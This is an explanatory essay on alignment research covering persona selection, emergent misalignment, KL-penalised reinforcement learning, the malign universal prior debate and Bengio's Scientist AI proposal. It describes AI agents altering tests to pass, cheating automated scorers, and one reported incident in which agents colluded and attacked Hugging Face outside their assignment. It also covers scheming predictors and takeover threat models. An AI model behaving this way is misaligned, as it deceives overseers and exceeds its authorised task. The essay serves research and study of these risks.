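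A rough calculation shows why a model that updates on evidence would change so much after training on 6,000 examples of unrequested insecure code. Suppose the model starts out 99.9% confident that the assistant is decent, and a malicious assistant would write such code ten times as often as a decent one. Three examples would then make the two possibilities about equally likely, and six would make malice about a thousand times more likely.

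But real training doesn't follow this arithmetic closely. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. If each secure example had offset only one insecure example, the model would have needed thousands. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as literal conditioning.

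### Is there anything behind the character?

If the persona selection model fully explains how an AI assistant behaves, developers can make the assistant safe by giving the Assistant character safe intentions. Marks and colleagues aren't sure that it does, and they describe several possibilities that differ in how much the network pursues goals of its own.

In one extreme view, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the friendly Assistant as a mask. It has alien goals and could drop the mask when that suited it. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. The network has no goals of its own, though the Assistant may have some.

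Between these is what they call a router, which switches the model between personas. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users talking. The model might learn to switch personas until it finds one that holds the user's attention. None of the personas needs to care about keeping users talking, but the switching still serves that goal. A router could also deceive users without any persona lying. In their example, developers want a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model normally plays Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but when someone mentions those games it switches to Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Bob honestly says that he doesn't know, so an investigator who studied either character alone would find nothing wrong.

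An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a post-trained model is no longer a pure predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide the next task, and had the model continue the user's words. The task was a harmless question about dice if the coin landed heads, and a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, whereas the same model before post-training usually gave each about 50% in experiments of this kind. A good predictor has no reason to expect the coin to land on the harmless task more often. The network may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's preferences may have influenced its predictions about everyone else. Marks and colleagues don't consider the result conclusive.

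They expect that a network will normally reuse the personas it has rather than build a new agent from nothing, because reuse is an easy way to fit the training. But reinforcement learning can build an agent from nothing, as it did with programs that learned chess and Go entirely by playing themselves and had no personas to draw on. Whether an assistant's training does something similar depends partly on how strongly it optimizes for reward, which we can calculate exactly for one common form of reinforcement learning.

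### When reinforcement learning is conditioning

If a developer simply maximises reward, the best possible model produces only the highest-scoring text, over and over. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original predictor. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ gives the original probabilities, π gives the new ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts x that the new model writes. It measures how much evidence, on average, one of these texts gives that the new model wrote it and not the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

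Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best model for this objective is

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one text to another must gain nothing, so any difference in reward has to equal β times the difference in log(π/π₀). It follows that log π(x) is log π₀(x) plus r(x)/β plus a constant.

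This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original predictor is the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, the probability of some evidence given each text. A developer who rewards polite letters is in effect updating the model on the evidence that somebody judged the letter polite. The penalty determines how strong that evidence is. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole sequences of an agent's actions.

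When the penalty β is small, the reward acts as overwhelming evidence. Suppose a coding assistant faces a task it can't solve honestly, and once in a million attempts it alters the tests that check its work. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. At β = 0.05, the reward multiplies the odds of cheating by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which raises them from one in a million to about 485 to 1.

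| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Chance of cheating at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The change is sudden. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 still leaves cheating rare, and halving it again makes cheating nearly certain.

The same arithmetic explains how an assistant can do things that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a solution takes forty steps and the original model gets each step right 70% of the time. It completes all forty about once in 1.6 million attempts, too rarely to be useful. If a full solution receives a reward of 1 and everything else receives 0, the best model at β = 0.05 succeeds more than 99% of the time.

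Cheating takes over on impossible tasks, where only cheating earns the reward. When honest work can earn the same reward, honest solutions and cheating keep their original odds relative to each other, as do any texts with equal rewards. If the assistant could solve the coding task honestly once in a thousand attempts, honest solutions would start out a thousand times as common as cheating and stay that way, so the optimum at β = 0.05 would cheat only about 0.1% of the time.

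Reinforcement learning therefore amounts to conditioning when there is a penalty for moving away from the original predictor, training gets close to the optimum, and the network can represent that optimum. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Hubinger and colleagues say that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the divergence.

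Even exact conditioning can be dangerous, because a strong reward can point to a malign author just as an improbable prompt can.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't guarantee safety. Even if the original predictor imitates decent people, the new model can stay close to the predictor without behaving as decent people would.

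One problem is that A can be close to B in this sense, and B close to C, while A is far from C. Suppose a doctor never forges prescriptions, and a model trained on her letters gives forgery a probability of one in a thousand because her letters don't rule it out. The model is very close to the doctor by the usual measure. A second model that forges one time in a thousand is as close as possible to the first. But its divergence from the doctor is infinite, because a single forgery proves that she isn't the author.

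Their main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. It takes an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a description of the human, and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). Let U be the goal that reinforcement learning rewards, let E be an event that happens for the first time, and let v be any score below the highest possible one. From the moment E happens, there is a way of acting that scores above v and whose total divergence from the imitator is less than

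[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2.

K(·) is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a fairly small constant. The formula doesn't depend on how decent the human was or how much data the imitator has seen.

The proof starts from a program that describes the human well. Adding a few lines makes a program that behaves exactly like the human until E and then does whatever scores best. If the extra lines take Δ bits, the new program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data before then can change that ratio. For example, suppose a clinic has numbered its patients up to 999,999. The doctor's whole career is equally good evidence that she is kind and that she is kind only until patient number 1,000,000.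 The imitator gives the second hypothesis very little weight, but a system trained for reward can exploit it. The system incurs the penalty for switching only once. A few hundred bits spread over a million actions is less than a thousandth of a bit per action, too little for a per-action penalty to have much effect.

More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They mention self-driving car developers, who keep encountering road conditions that their enormous data sets don't contain.

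Cohen and Hutter's argument that plain imitation is safe relies on data outweighing simplicity, which can't happen here. A plain imitator would still have only a tiny probability of acting on the strange description, but reinforcement learning searches for such possibilities and makes them likely.

The theorem doesn't show that real training would find these policies. No real network considers every program, and the danger depends on assuming that the highest rewards come from harmful acts, such as taking control of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure, so they tested part of the argument experimentally.

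In one experiment, researchers trained an agent, starting from the language model Mixtral, to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student sounded. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral for each 256-token conversation. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to routinely do something that Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 times.

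The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and each empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their budgets early in the conversation to establish the silence, and needed almost none to continue it. With 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. When another model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

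Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student said, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral had learned from. The result also fits badly with persona selection, because the reward readily explains the agent's behaviour, while it is hard to think of a character who would teach like this.

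One proposed remedy is to penalise the assistant for departing from a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Under the design's assumptions, the imitator is never more likely than the human to choose a given action on its own, so staying close to the imitator means staying close to the human. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical language model that works this way.

### Does training erode safety or select a character?

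Optimists about training think it can select a good character from the many a simulator contains. Marks and colleagues expect the remaining dangers to look familiar, such as ambition or resentment, and expect researchers to be able to find them inside the network using features like those that control emergent misalignment. Others think training mostly erodes safety. They can point to Cohen and colleagues' silent teachers, or to training on insecure code, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes in its subtitle as eroding safety alignment.

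Fine-tuning on bad advice can add a bad character as well as erode earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query, so it had no safety training to lose. It initially scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, but it wasn't malicious in general. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training, so lost safety training can't be the whole explanation. Vetter and colleagues found signs of both effects. Fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant.

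The two views correspond to small and large values of r/β in the formula for the optimum. When r/β is small, the original predictor's probabilities matter most, and training shifts the balance among characters that were already plausible. When r/β is large, training favours almost any behaviour that scores better, however unlikely it was for any character. More training with rewards should therefore make the persona selection model less accurate. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen, although they didn't notice it in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. In a shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that they explain everything.

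Selecting a good character also requires rewards that a good character can earn. An honest assistant given an impossible task reports that it can't do it and earns no reward. If developers reward passing the tests on enough such tasks, which requires cheating, they select against honesty, however carefully they wrote the character. They could instead reward honest reports of failure, or use inoculation prompting, which tells the model that any way of passing is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats but has less reason to infer that its character is generally dishonest.

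### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents, meant to be working separately on a cybersecurity test, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, their main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

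This behavior looks very much like a result of training on reward. The agents kept trying to get a passing score after honest work had become useless, as the coding example would lead us to expect when training rewards success and some tasks are impossible. A fictional villain would be a worse explanation, because the villains that emergent misalignment brings out want to harm or control people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

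Reward explains other parts of their behaviour less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and one reasoned that this would be altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. The agents also differed from one another. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed to one that called another agent's plan malicious and refused to take part. Team loyalty and individual scruples are easier to understand as traits of characters that the model learned from people. But training may have rewarded cooperation too. Greenblatt mentions OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover that use.

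In the most plausible account, rewards would explain what the agents wanted, and human characters would explain much of how they pursued it. The agents would then resemble a team of stubborn contestants who care more about winning than about the rules. Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture on a smaller scale. Models that they trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. These models still scored 0% on the test for broad malice, but the feature linked to morally questionable characters had become more active.

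The agents' written reasoning can't settle this, because it shows what they said they were doing, not how training led them to do it. OpenAI could run the same impossible tasks on earlier versions of the model, from before and during reinforcement learning, to see when the cheating began. It could also remove the scorer. A character who likes to cheat should keep cheating, while a habit produced by rewards might stop, or might continue because training had reinforced it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives, preferably with independent researchers.

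## Simulated civilisations in the universal prior

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can only guess what a superhuman character would do. A predictor with unlimited computation could instead simulate a whole civilisation, from the first living cells onwards, and read off what its members did. Such a predictor is a mathematical ideal that nobody can build, but it is the purest case of a predictor simulating agents more capable than its users. Since 2016, researchers have argued about whether the simulated agents could take control of the predictions.

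### A predictor that tries every program

Researchers call this ideal Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as a general theoretical ideal for predicting sequences generated by a computable process. The predictor starts with every program in a chosen programming language that prints a string of bits. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so a program 20 bits shorter than another counts about a million times as much. It then discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts the next bit from the weights of the rest.

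Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 1. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

These starting weights form the universal prior, and they provably work well in one respect. If some program of L bits predicts the data, then Solomonoff induction's total loss, over all the predictions it ever makes, is at most L bits more than that program's (using base-2 logarithms). This is because the program has a weight of 2^(−L) in the mixture, so the mixture gives the data at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the program gives them.

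The ideal also has two well-known problems. No computer can carry it out, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever print its next bit. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages increases the length of the shortest program for a given output by at most the length of a translator, but that translator can be long.

### How a civilisation could control the predictions

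The shortest way to write a program can be indirect. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes a hypothetical version of the programming language Python in which every letter must be typed ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs text as code. For nearly every program, the shortest way to write it in the new language is to type each letter of exec ten times and then give the command ordinary Python to run. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

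Suppose the data are what a certain person types. A program could simulate her and her surroundings, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and print what she types. The universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth because it started out simpler, and Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize long running times. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe is simpler than ours, this program might be shorter than one that simulates ours directly, just as going through exec was shorter.

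Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that programs of this last kind could dominate the predictions. His argument is informal, unlike the bound on total loss, which is a theorem. It starts with very short programs, which can produce rich universes. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and programmers have written the game in as few as 6 bytes. In some simple universes, life will probably evolve, and intelligent beings will slowly spread until they control most of what happens. The program also needs a rule for turning events in its universe into output, such as reading one cell at regular intervals.

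The inhabitants eventually work out the laws of their universe and notice that a short program would produce it. They realise that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior gives some weight to what happens in their world. They work out which civilisations might use such a predictor for important decisions, and what data those predictors would receive. They then write those data in the places in their world that a program would be most likely to read. A program that simulates their world and reads from those places predicts correctly, and it gains weight as its rivals fail. When a prediction matters enough to the inhabitants, they send a false one, which might lead people in our world to build an AI that shares the inhabitants' goals.

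Xu argues that a program simulating a civilisation needs no extra code to predict well and then turn malign, because the inhabitants decide to do this themselves. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem about reinforcement learning, the malign program did need a few extra lines specifying when to switch, which made it longer than a program that just predicts well.

### Counting the bits

A civilisation can only take over if its program is short compared with honest programs that predict equally well. Xu guesses that specifying the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an output rule might take about 16 bytes, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks the data that identify an important decision contain at least a million bytes. This leaves plenty of room to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about that decision, so such a program could exist, but it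 doesn't show that the program would be shorter than an honest one.

The inhabitants may have an advantage, which Christiano calls the anthropic update. A program that models our universe directly has to specify where in the universe the data come from. For example, picking one atom out of 10^80 takes 266 bits. The inhabitants care only about data that someone will use for an important decision. If there are a billion predictors worth influencing, and the inhabitants choose one at random and imitate its data, they will choose ours one time in a billion, which is equivalent to 30 bits. With these invented numbers they save 236 bits, which may be more than it takes to describe their universe.

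They could also concentrate on predictors whose programming language makes their own universe especially short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If he is right, targeting only the important decisions in those universes would multiply the inhabitants' weight by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. As a defence, he suggests using very precise historical data to choose the predictor's language. The inhabitants would then be unable to predict which language to target, though some of them might have enough computing power to simulate the history.

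### Leaving out the middlemen

Christiano's argument is one of six that Cohen and Hutter answer. They name it after Descartes's worry that a demon might be faking everything he saw. They compare three explanations of a set of human actions. The first describes how Earth works and where on Earth the data come from. The second describes the data as coming from an important and exploitable world, then specifies which world and where in it. The third describes intelligent beings who choose an important and exploitable world and broadcast data from it.

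A program could directly use any method the beings use to choose a world, so Cohen and Hutter think that adding the beings only makes the explanation longer. The direct program would also be safe, since it contains nobody who wants to deceive us.

On this view, the 236 bits in the example give the beings no advantage over the direct program, which also has to consider only the billion important predictors and also needs 30 bits to pick ours. Cohen and Hutter say the beings have to locate the data too, so Christiano was mistaken when he suggested that the bits needed to do so give the beings a chance to do better. He seemed to accept this in an earlier discussion, but they had trouble getting a clear answer from him later.

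They also doubt that intelligent beings would try the plan, because it would take a lot of resources, would probably fail, and would give the beings no way to find out whether it worked.

Christiano replied that the direct program may not be simple, because whoever writes it has to define an important prediction and describe the universal prior in the predictor's own programming language. A universe with simple laws can instead produce beings who work these things out for themselves. Cohen thinks the difficulty applies just as much to the beings, because their universe has to develop the same machinery from its own simple laws. They disagree about whether it takes a shorter program to state the definition explicitly or to simulate a universe containing someone who can discover it, and nobody has written out either program.

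### Can the inhabitants find the output?

The longest exchange took place in 2021, in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. His main objection was that the inhabitants can't see what their program prints. In the model of a computer he uses, a program does its calculations on some tapes and writes its output on another, which it can never read. Nothing in the simulated universe depends on the output tape, so no experiment can show the inhabitants which of their actions affect it. His example is a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Even inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would face 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38.

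Christiano replied that an honest program has the same problem. Of all the ways to turn events in a universe into output, only a tiny fraction read a particular camera on Earth, and the civilisation only has to be easier to read than that. It could write its message in star-sized clumps of matter or unprecedented high-energy experiments, build a quadrillion cameras, or do all of these at once. If the inhabitants get the code backwards, the program prints 1 wherever they meant 0. Its predictions are then wrong from the start, so the predictor discards it and nobody receives the reversed message.

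They also disagreed about the resources a civilisation would need. Christiano suggested that it could go ahead with a probability of 1% and lose only about 7 bits. Cohen compared this to buying $100 shoes with a probability of 1%, which costs a dollar on average but gets the buyer the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano answered that influence doesn't fall in proportion to the probability of going ahead. If the civilisation's programs outweigh the honest ones by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the weight, and if half of them drop out, the rest still have 99.8%.

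Cohen eventually gave rough estimates of what each route would cost in bits:

| What the program has to specify | Through a civilisation | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | |
| The output has not started by then | 18 | |
| The inhabitants guess correctly how to control it | 40 | |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | |
| They decide to send something false later | 5 | |
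| A direct definition of important data | | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 30 |

A gap of 66 bits favours the direct program by about 7 × 10^19 to 1. But Cohen was very unsure of these numbers. He thought an hour's work could lead him to any estimate from 18 to 150 bits for the inhabitants' guess about the output alone.

Christiano then proposed a program that searches many possible worlds for patterns that someone seems to have made to influence a predictor. Cohen agreed that this would save a lot of bits. His very preliminary view was that the number of bits needed to search for such patterns would be within 8 to 15 of the number needed to search for important data. Christiano thought the patterns were clearly easier to specify, and they didn't reach agreement. It's hard to trust either side's totals much, because this one suggestion removed much of a 66-bit gap.

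### A predictor that the inhabitants can't use either

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist raised a different objection. Nobody can compute the universal prior, including anyone who lives inside a program. The inhabitants therefore can't simulate a world where someone uses it, so they can't work out how to use their influence over the ideal predictor. They can only study worlds where people use an approximation, and any practical approximation would favour fast programs. A program that runs a whole universe before printing anything is extremely slow, so its inhabitants would have little influence over practical predictors.

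The inhabitants would also have trouble timing their message. To see how a predictor would receive it, they would have to simulate a predictor that is simulating them. The copy of their world inside that simulation would run much more slowly than the original, so by the time the copy reached the moment when the predictor reads the message, that moment would be long past for the inhabitants.

One commenter replied that people often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. If a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess how to win its trust without reproducing the government and the other nine experts. The commenter also argued that theories about idealised systems are often useful, and that we can adjust later for how real systems differ. nostalgebraist responded that small differences sometimes change the result completely. The layer of air right next to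 an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

The example of the experts shows that the plan is possible in principle. But experts have usually seen how governments treat advice, whereas the inhabitants in Christiano's own story send messages indefinitely without ever learning whether anyone received them.

### Would we have to believe it too?

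Cohen and Hutter add that if a civilisation were the simplest explanation of the predictor's data, we should also believe that something like Descartes's demon is faking our lives. Cole Wyeth used to find a similar thought reassuring. He reasoned that if the evidence favours being in a simulation, a predictor that takes this seriously is reasoning well, and nobody has attacked it.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why this no longer fully satisfies him. People know that anything that reasons about the world is part of it and runs on a brain or a computer, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this. Its data could equally have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to explain why they come from a robot that makes decisions. The hypothesis that the data come from beings who simulate only decision makers would explain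 this, so the predictor may give it more weight than we should.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, and life probably has to evolve there quickly, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants need huge amounts of computation, and they have to care a great deal about universes they will never visit. Several civilisations with different aims might also interfere with each other. Xu responds that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each agree to act with a probability of 1%.

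A hypothesis that predicts interference by simulators also loses weight whenever they could interfere but don't. If it gives them a 10% chance of interfering at each important moment, then after fifty such moments have passed normally, it has lost 99.5% of its weight relative to an honest hypothesis. Wyeth concludes that the argument for a malign universal prior isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

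### A simulation run by a future AI

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) claims that a more general argument can reach Christiano's conclusion without Solomonoff induction. Hubinger and colleagues use the term anthropic capture for a danger of this more general kind, in which a predictor assigns high probability to its data coming from a simulation run by a future AI. It then predicts what the AI will show it next instead of what will happen in the real world. This goes further than inferring that a malign AI wrote one document, because the AI would be supplying all of the predictor's data.

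A future AI in our own world would have a much easier job than a civilisation in another universe, because it wouldn't have to discover our existence by studying possible laws of physics. It could also reuse the records of what people had given the predictor, as a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* pointed out.

The predictor's confidence that it is in a simulation could depend heavily on how it counts copies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a future AI will run 1,000 simulations that match the predictor's data. If the predictor treats every matching situation as equally likely, there are on average ten simulated situations for each real one, so it will be 91% confident that it is in a simulation. If it instead divides that future's 1% probability among the copies there, its confidence will be just under 1%. Philosophers disagree about which method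 is right, and nobody knows which, if either, a trained network would use.

The same question comes up in Solomonoff induction. Wei Dai, whose argument Wyeth quotes, imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our planet, each with about the same weight as the real one. Someone replied in the discussion that running a trillion simulations doesn't give a civilisation a trillion times the weight of running one. The answer seems to depend on how a program finds a simulation. If it reads from a random place, a trillion copies make it a trillion times as likely to find one, which is equivalent to saving about 40 bits. If a short description such as "the first copy" already picks one out, the others add very little weight.

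A predictor that assigns a 91% probability to being in a simulation may still predict well. If it expects interference in only one prediction in a million, its answers will be almost the same as if it expected none. The danger is greatest for questions whose answers would matter to the AI running the simulation, such as whether a proposed AI design is safe. People would especially want to trust the predictor on those questions.

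### What carries over to neural networks

Developers train a neural network through small adjustments, not by listing and weighing every program. These adjustments are unlikely to lead to a complete simulation of another universe, because a partial simulation predicts nothing useful. A network also has too little computation for each token to run the history of a universe.

A mild preference for speed might not be enough to rule out such programs. One proposal, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. A program that takes 10^50 steps therefore gets a penalty of 166 bits. A small network with a million weights of 8 bits each takes 8 million bits to write down, so the prior could still strongly favour the slow program if it is much shorter. A strict time limit, like the one on a real network, is much more effective.

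Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. A computer could run it in principle, and its total loss has a similar bound. One commenter thought this bound was a good reason to trust it. Another said a program with goals of its own could stay within the bound and choose when to be wrong.

The second commenter seems to be right about what the bound proves. If the best honest program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor may lose up to 1,000 bits more than that program in total. The predictor loses only about 10 bits when it gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand, so the bound allows about a hundred such mistakes, and a scheming program might need only one. The commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules out such programs.

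Replying to nostalgebraist, one commenter described Christiano's argument as a special case of a wider worry that a powerful search for good predictors may find one with an agent inside it. In a neural network, this would be inner misalignment, with the agent forming during training instead of evolving in another universe. According to Xu, Christiano argues in roughly the same way that the assumptions built into neural networks are also likely to generalise catastrophically. This is a conjecture about training that the mathematics of the universal prior doesn't establish.

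A very capable network could also reason about simulators without running them. A reviewer of Xu's post tells a story in which wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being wants to help whoever summoned it, but after studying which kinds of civilisations are likely to exist, it decides that it is in a simulation and that the simulators are its real summoners, so it serves them instead. The reviewer thinks this could happen to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, forms its hypotheses directly about its own observations, and is clever enough to study other possible civilisations.

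Another commenter said this was unlike human reasoning, because people's loyalty to those in front of them usually outweighs abstract ideas. No theory about other universes would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. The reviewer replied that people do counterintuitive things when they believe that gods would send them to heaven or hell. But a pure predictor has no loyalties that could protect it or be exploited, so the risk depends on how much probability it gives to the hypothesis that simulators are sending its data. Training wouldn't directly favour that hypothesis, because if the simulators have always sent correct data, it makes the same predictions as an honest explanation.

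Christiano also recognised a problem for predictors that only reason about a civilisation. Its members gain nothing by sending messages unless the predictor's reasoning reflects what they choose. He said the probability falls if only a few civilisations think this way, and the argument fails if none do. A network would have to work out the choices of beings much cleverer than itself, in a universe nobody has observed. It might be confident that they would want to influence us and still not know which false answer they would send.

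## The Scientist AI proposal to model agents without acting as them

A model that predicts text always writes in somebody's voice, so its users have to worry about whose voice it is. Some researchers have proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that doesn't write as anyone. A user could ask it how likely a letter about eleven million dollars is to be a fraud, and it would answer "99%" without writing anything in the swindler's voice.

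Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a design of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They break agency down into intelligence, goals and affordances, which are ways of acting on the world. They want a machine with high intelligence but as few goals and affordances as possible. In their plan, a world model proposes causal theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable a claim is. Bengio's institute, LawZero, has since developed the plan further. Its non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes the two components as a generator checked by a neutral estimator.

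### Who said it, and is it true?

The Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. A language model trained on that page learns to write more like it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would instead turn the sentence into what they call a communication act, a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

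The model treats the truth of the claim itself as an unknown to estimate. During training, a component called the Explainer suggests statements that could account for each record. If the record is of someone making a claim, the suggestions must include the statement that the claim is true. Another component, the Predictor, assigns a probability to each statement, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the records better.

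Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. A careful journal would have a 90% chance of reporting that the drug works if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so a favourable report raises the probability that the drug works to 90%. The seller would have a 95% chance of praising the drug whether or not it works, so an advertisement leaves the probability at 50%. A language model asked to continue the advertisement would produce more praise.

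According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a Predictor trained this way has no incentive to imitate the goals and deceptions in human writing, because its task is to explain them. It would treat a prompt to ignore all previous instructions as evidence that somebody wrote it. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain some odd behaviour in current models, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

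A toy experiment in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that tracking truth helps prediction. Each training text made two factual claims, and the second was more likely to be true if the first was. A model could therefore lower its loss by tracking whether the text was truthful, and the network's internal representations of true and false statements became easy to separate. But the errors in the false statements were random. People often share the same misconceptions, and a model can predict those without identifying them as false.

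The main difficulty with the design is that the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "a careful expert would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that the same statement has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from many sources, so a wrong meaning should make the model's explanations worse. They present this as a premise to test. It seems most plausible for questions that measurements can settle, such as the boiling point of a liquid. It is weaker for a question like whether a new kind of AI will stay safe once it is far more capable than people, because there are no measurements to separate the truth from expert opinion.

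The Scientist AI proposal also accepts that a network could have beliefs it can't put into words. Getting a model to report everything it knows is an open problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and the proposal claims to solve only part of it.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Even an accurate predictor could have hidden goals. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make his prediction come true. To avoid rewarding such behaviour, Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, in which the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for what happens after someone uses its answers. It can still learn to forecast those effects when asked.

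The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.

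They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

But mistakes with a common cause aren't independent. If one Predictor in a billion always underestimated this kind of harm, R would be at least one in a billion, however many replies the chatbot sent. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't need independence, but they haven't established a value of R for any real danger.

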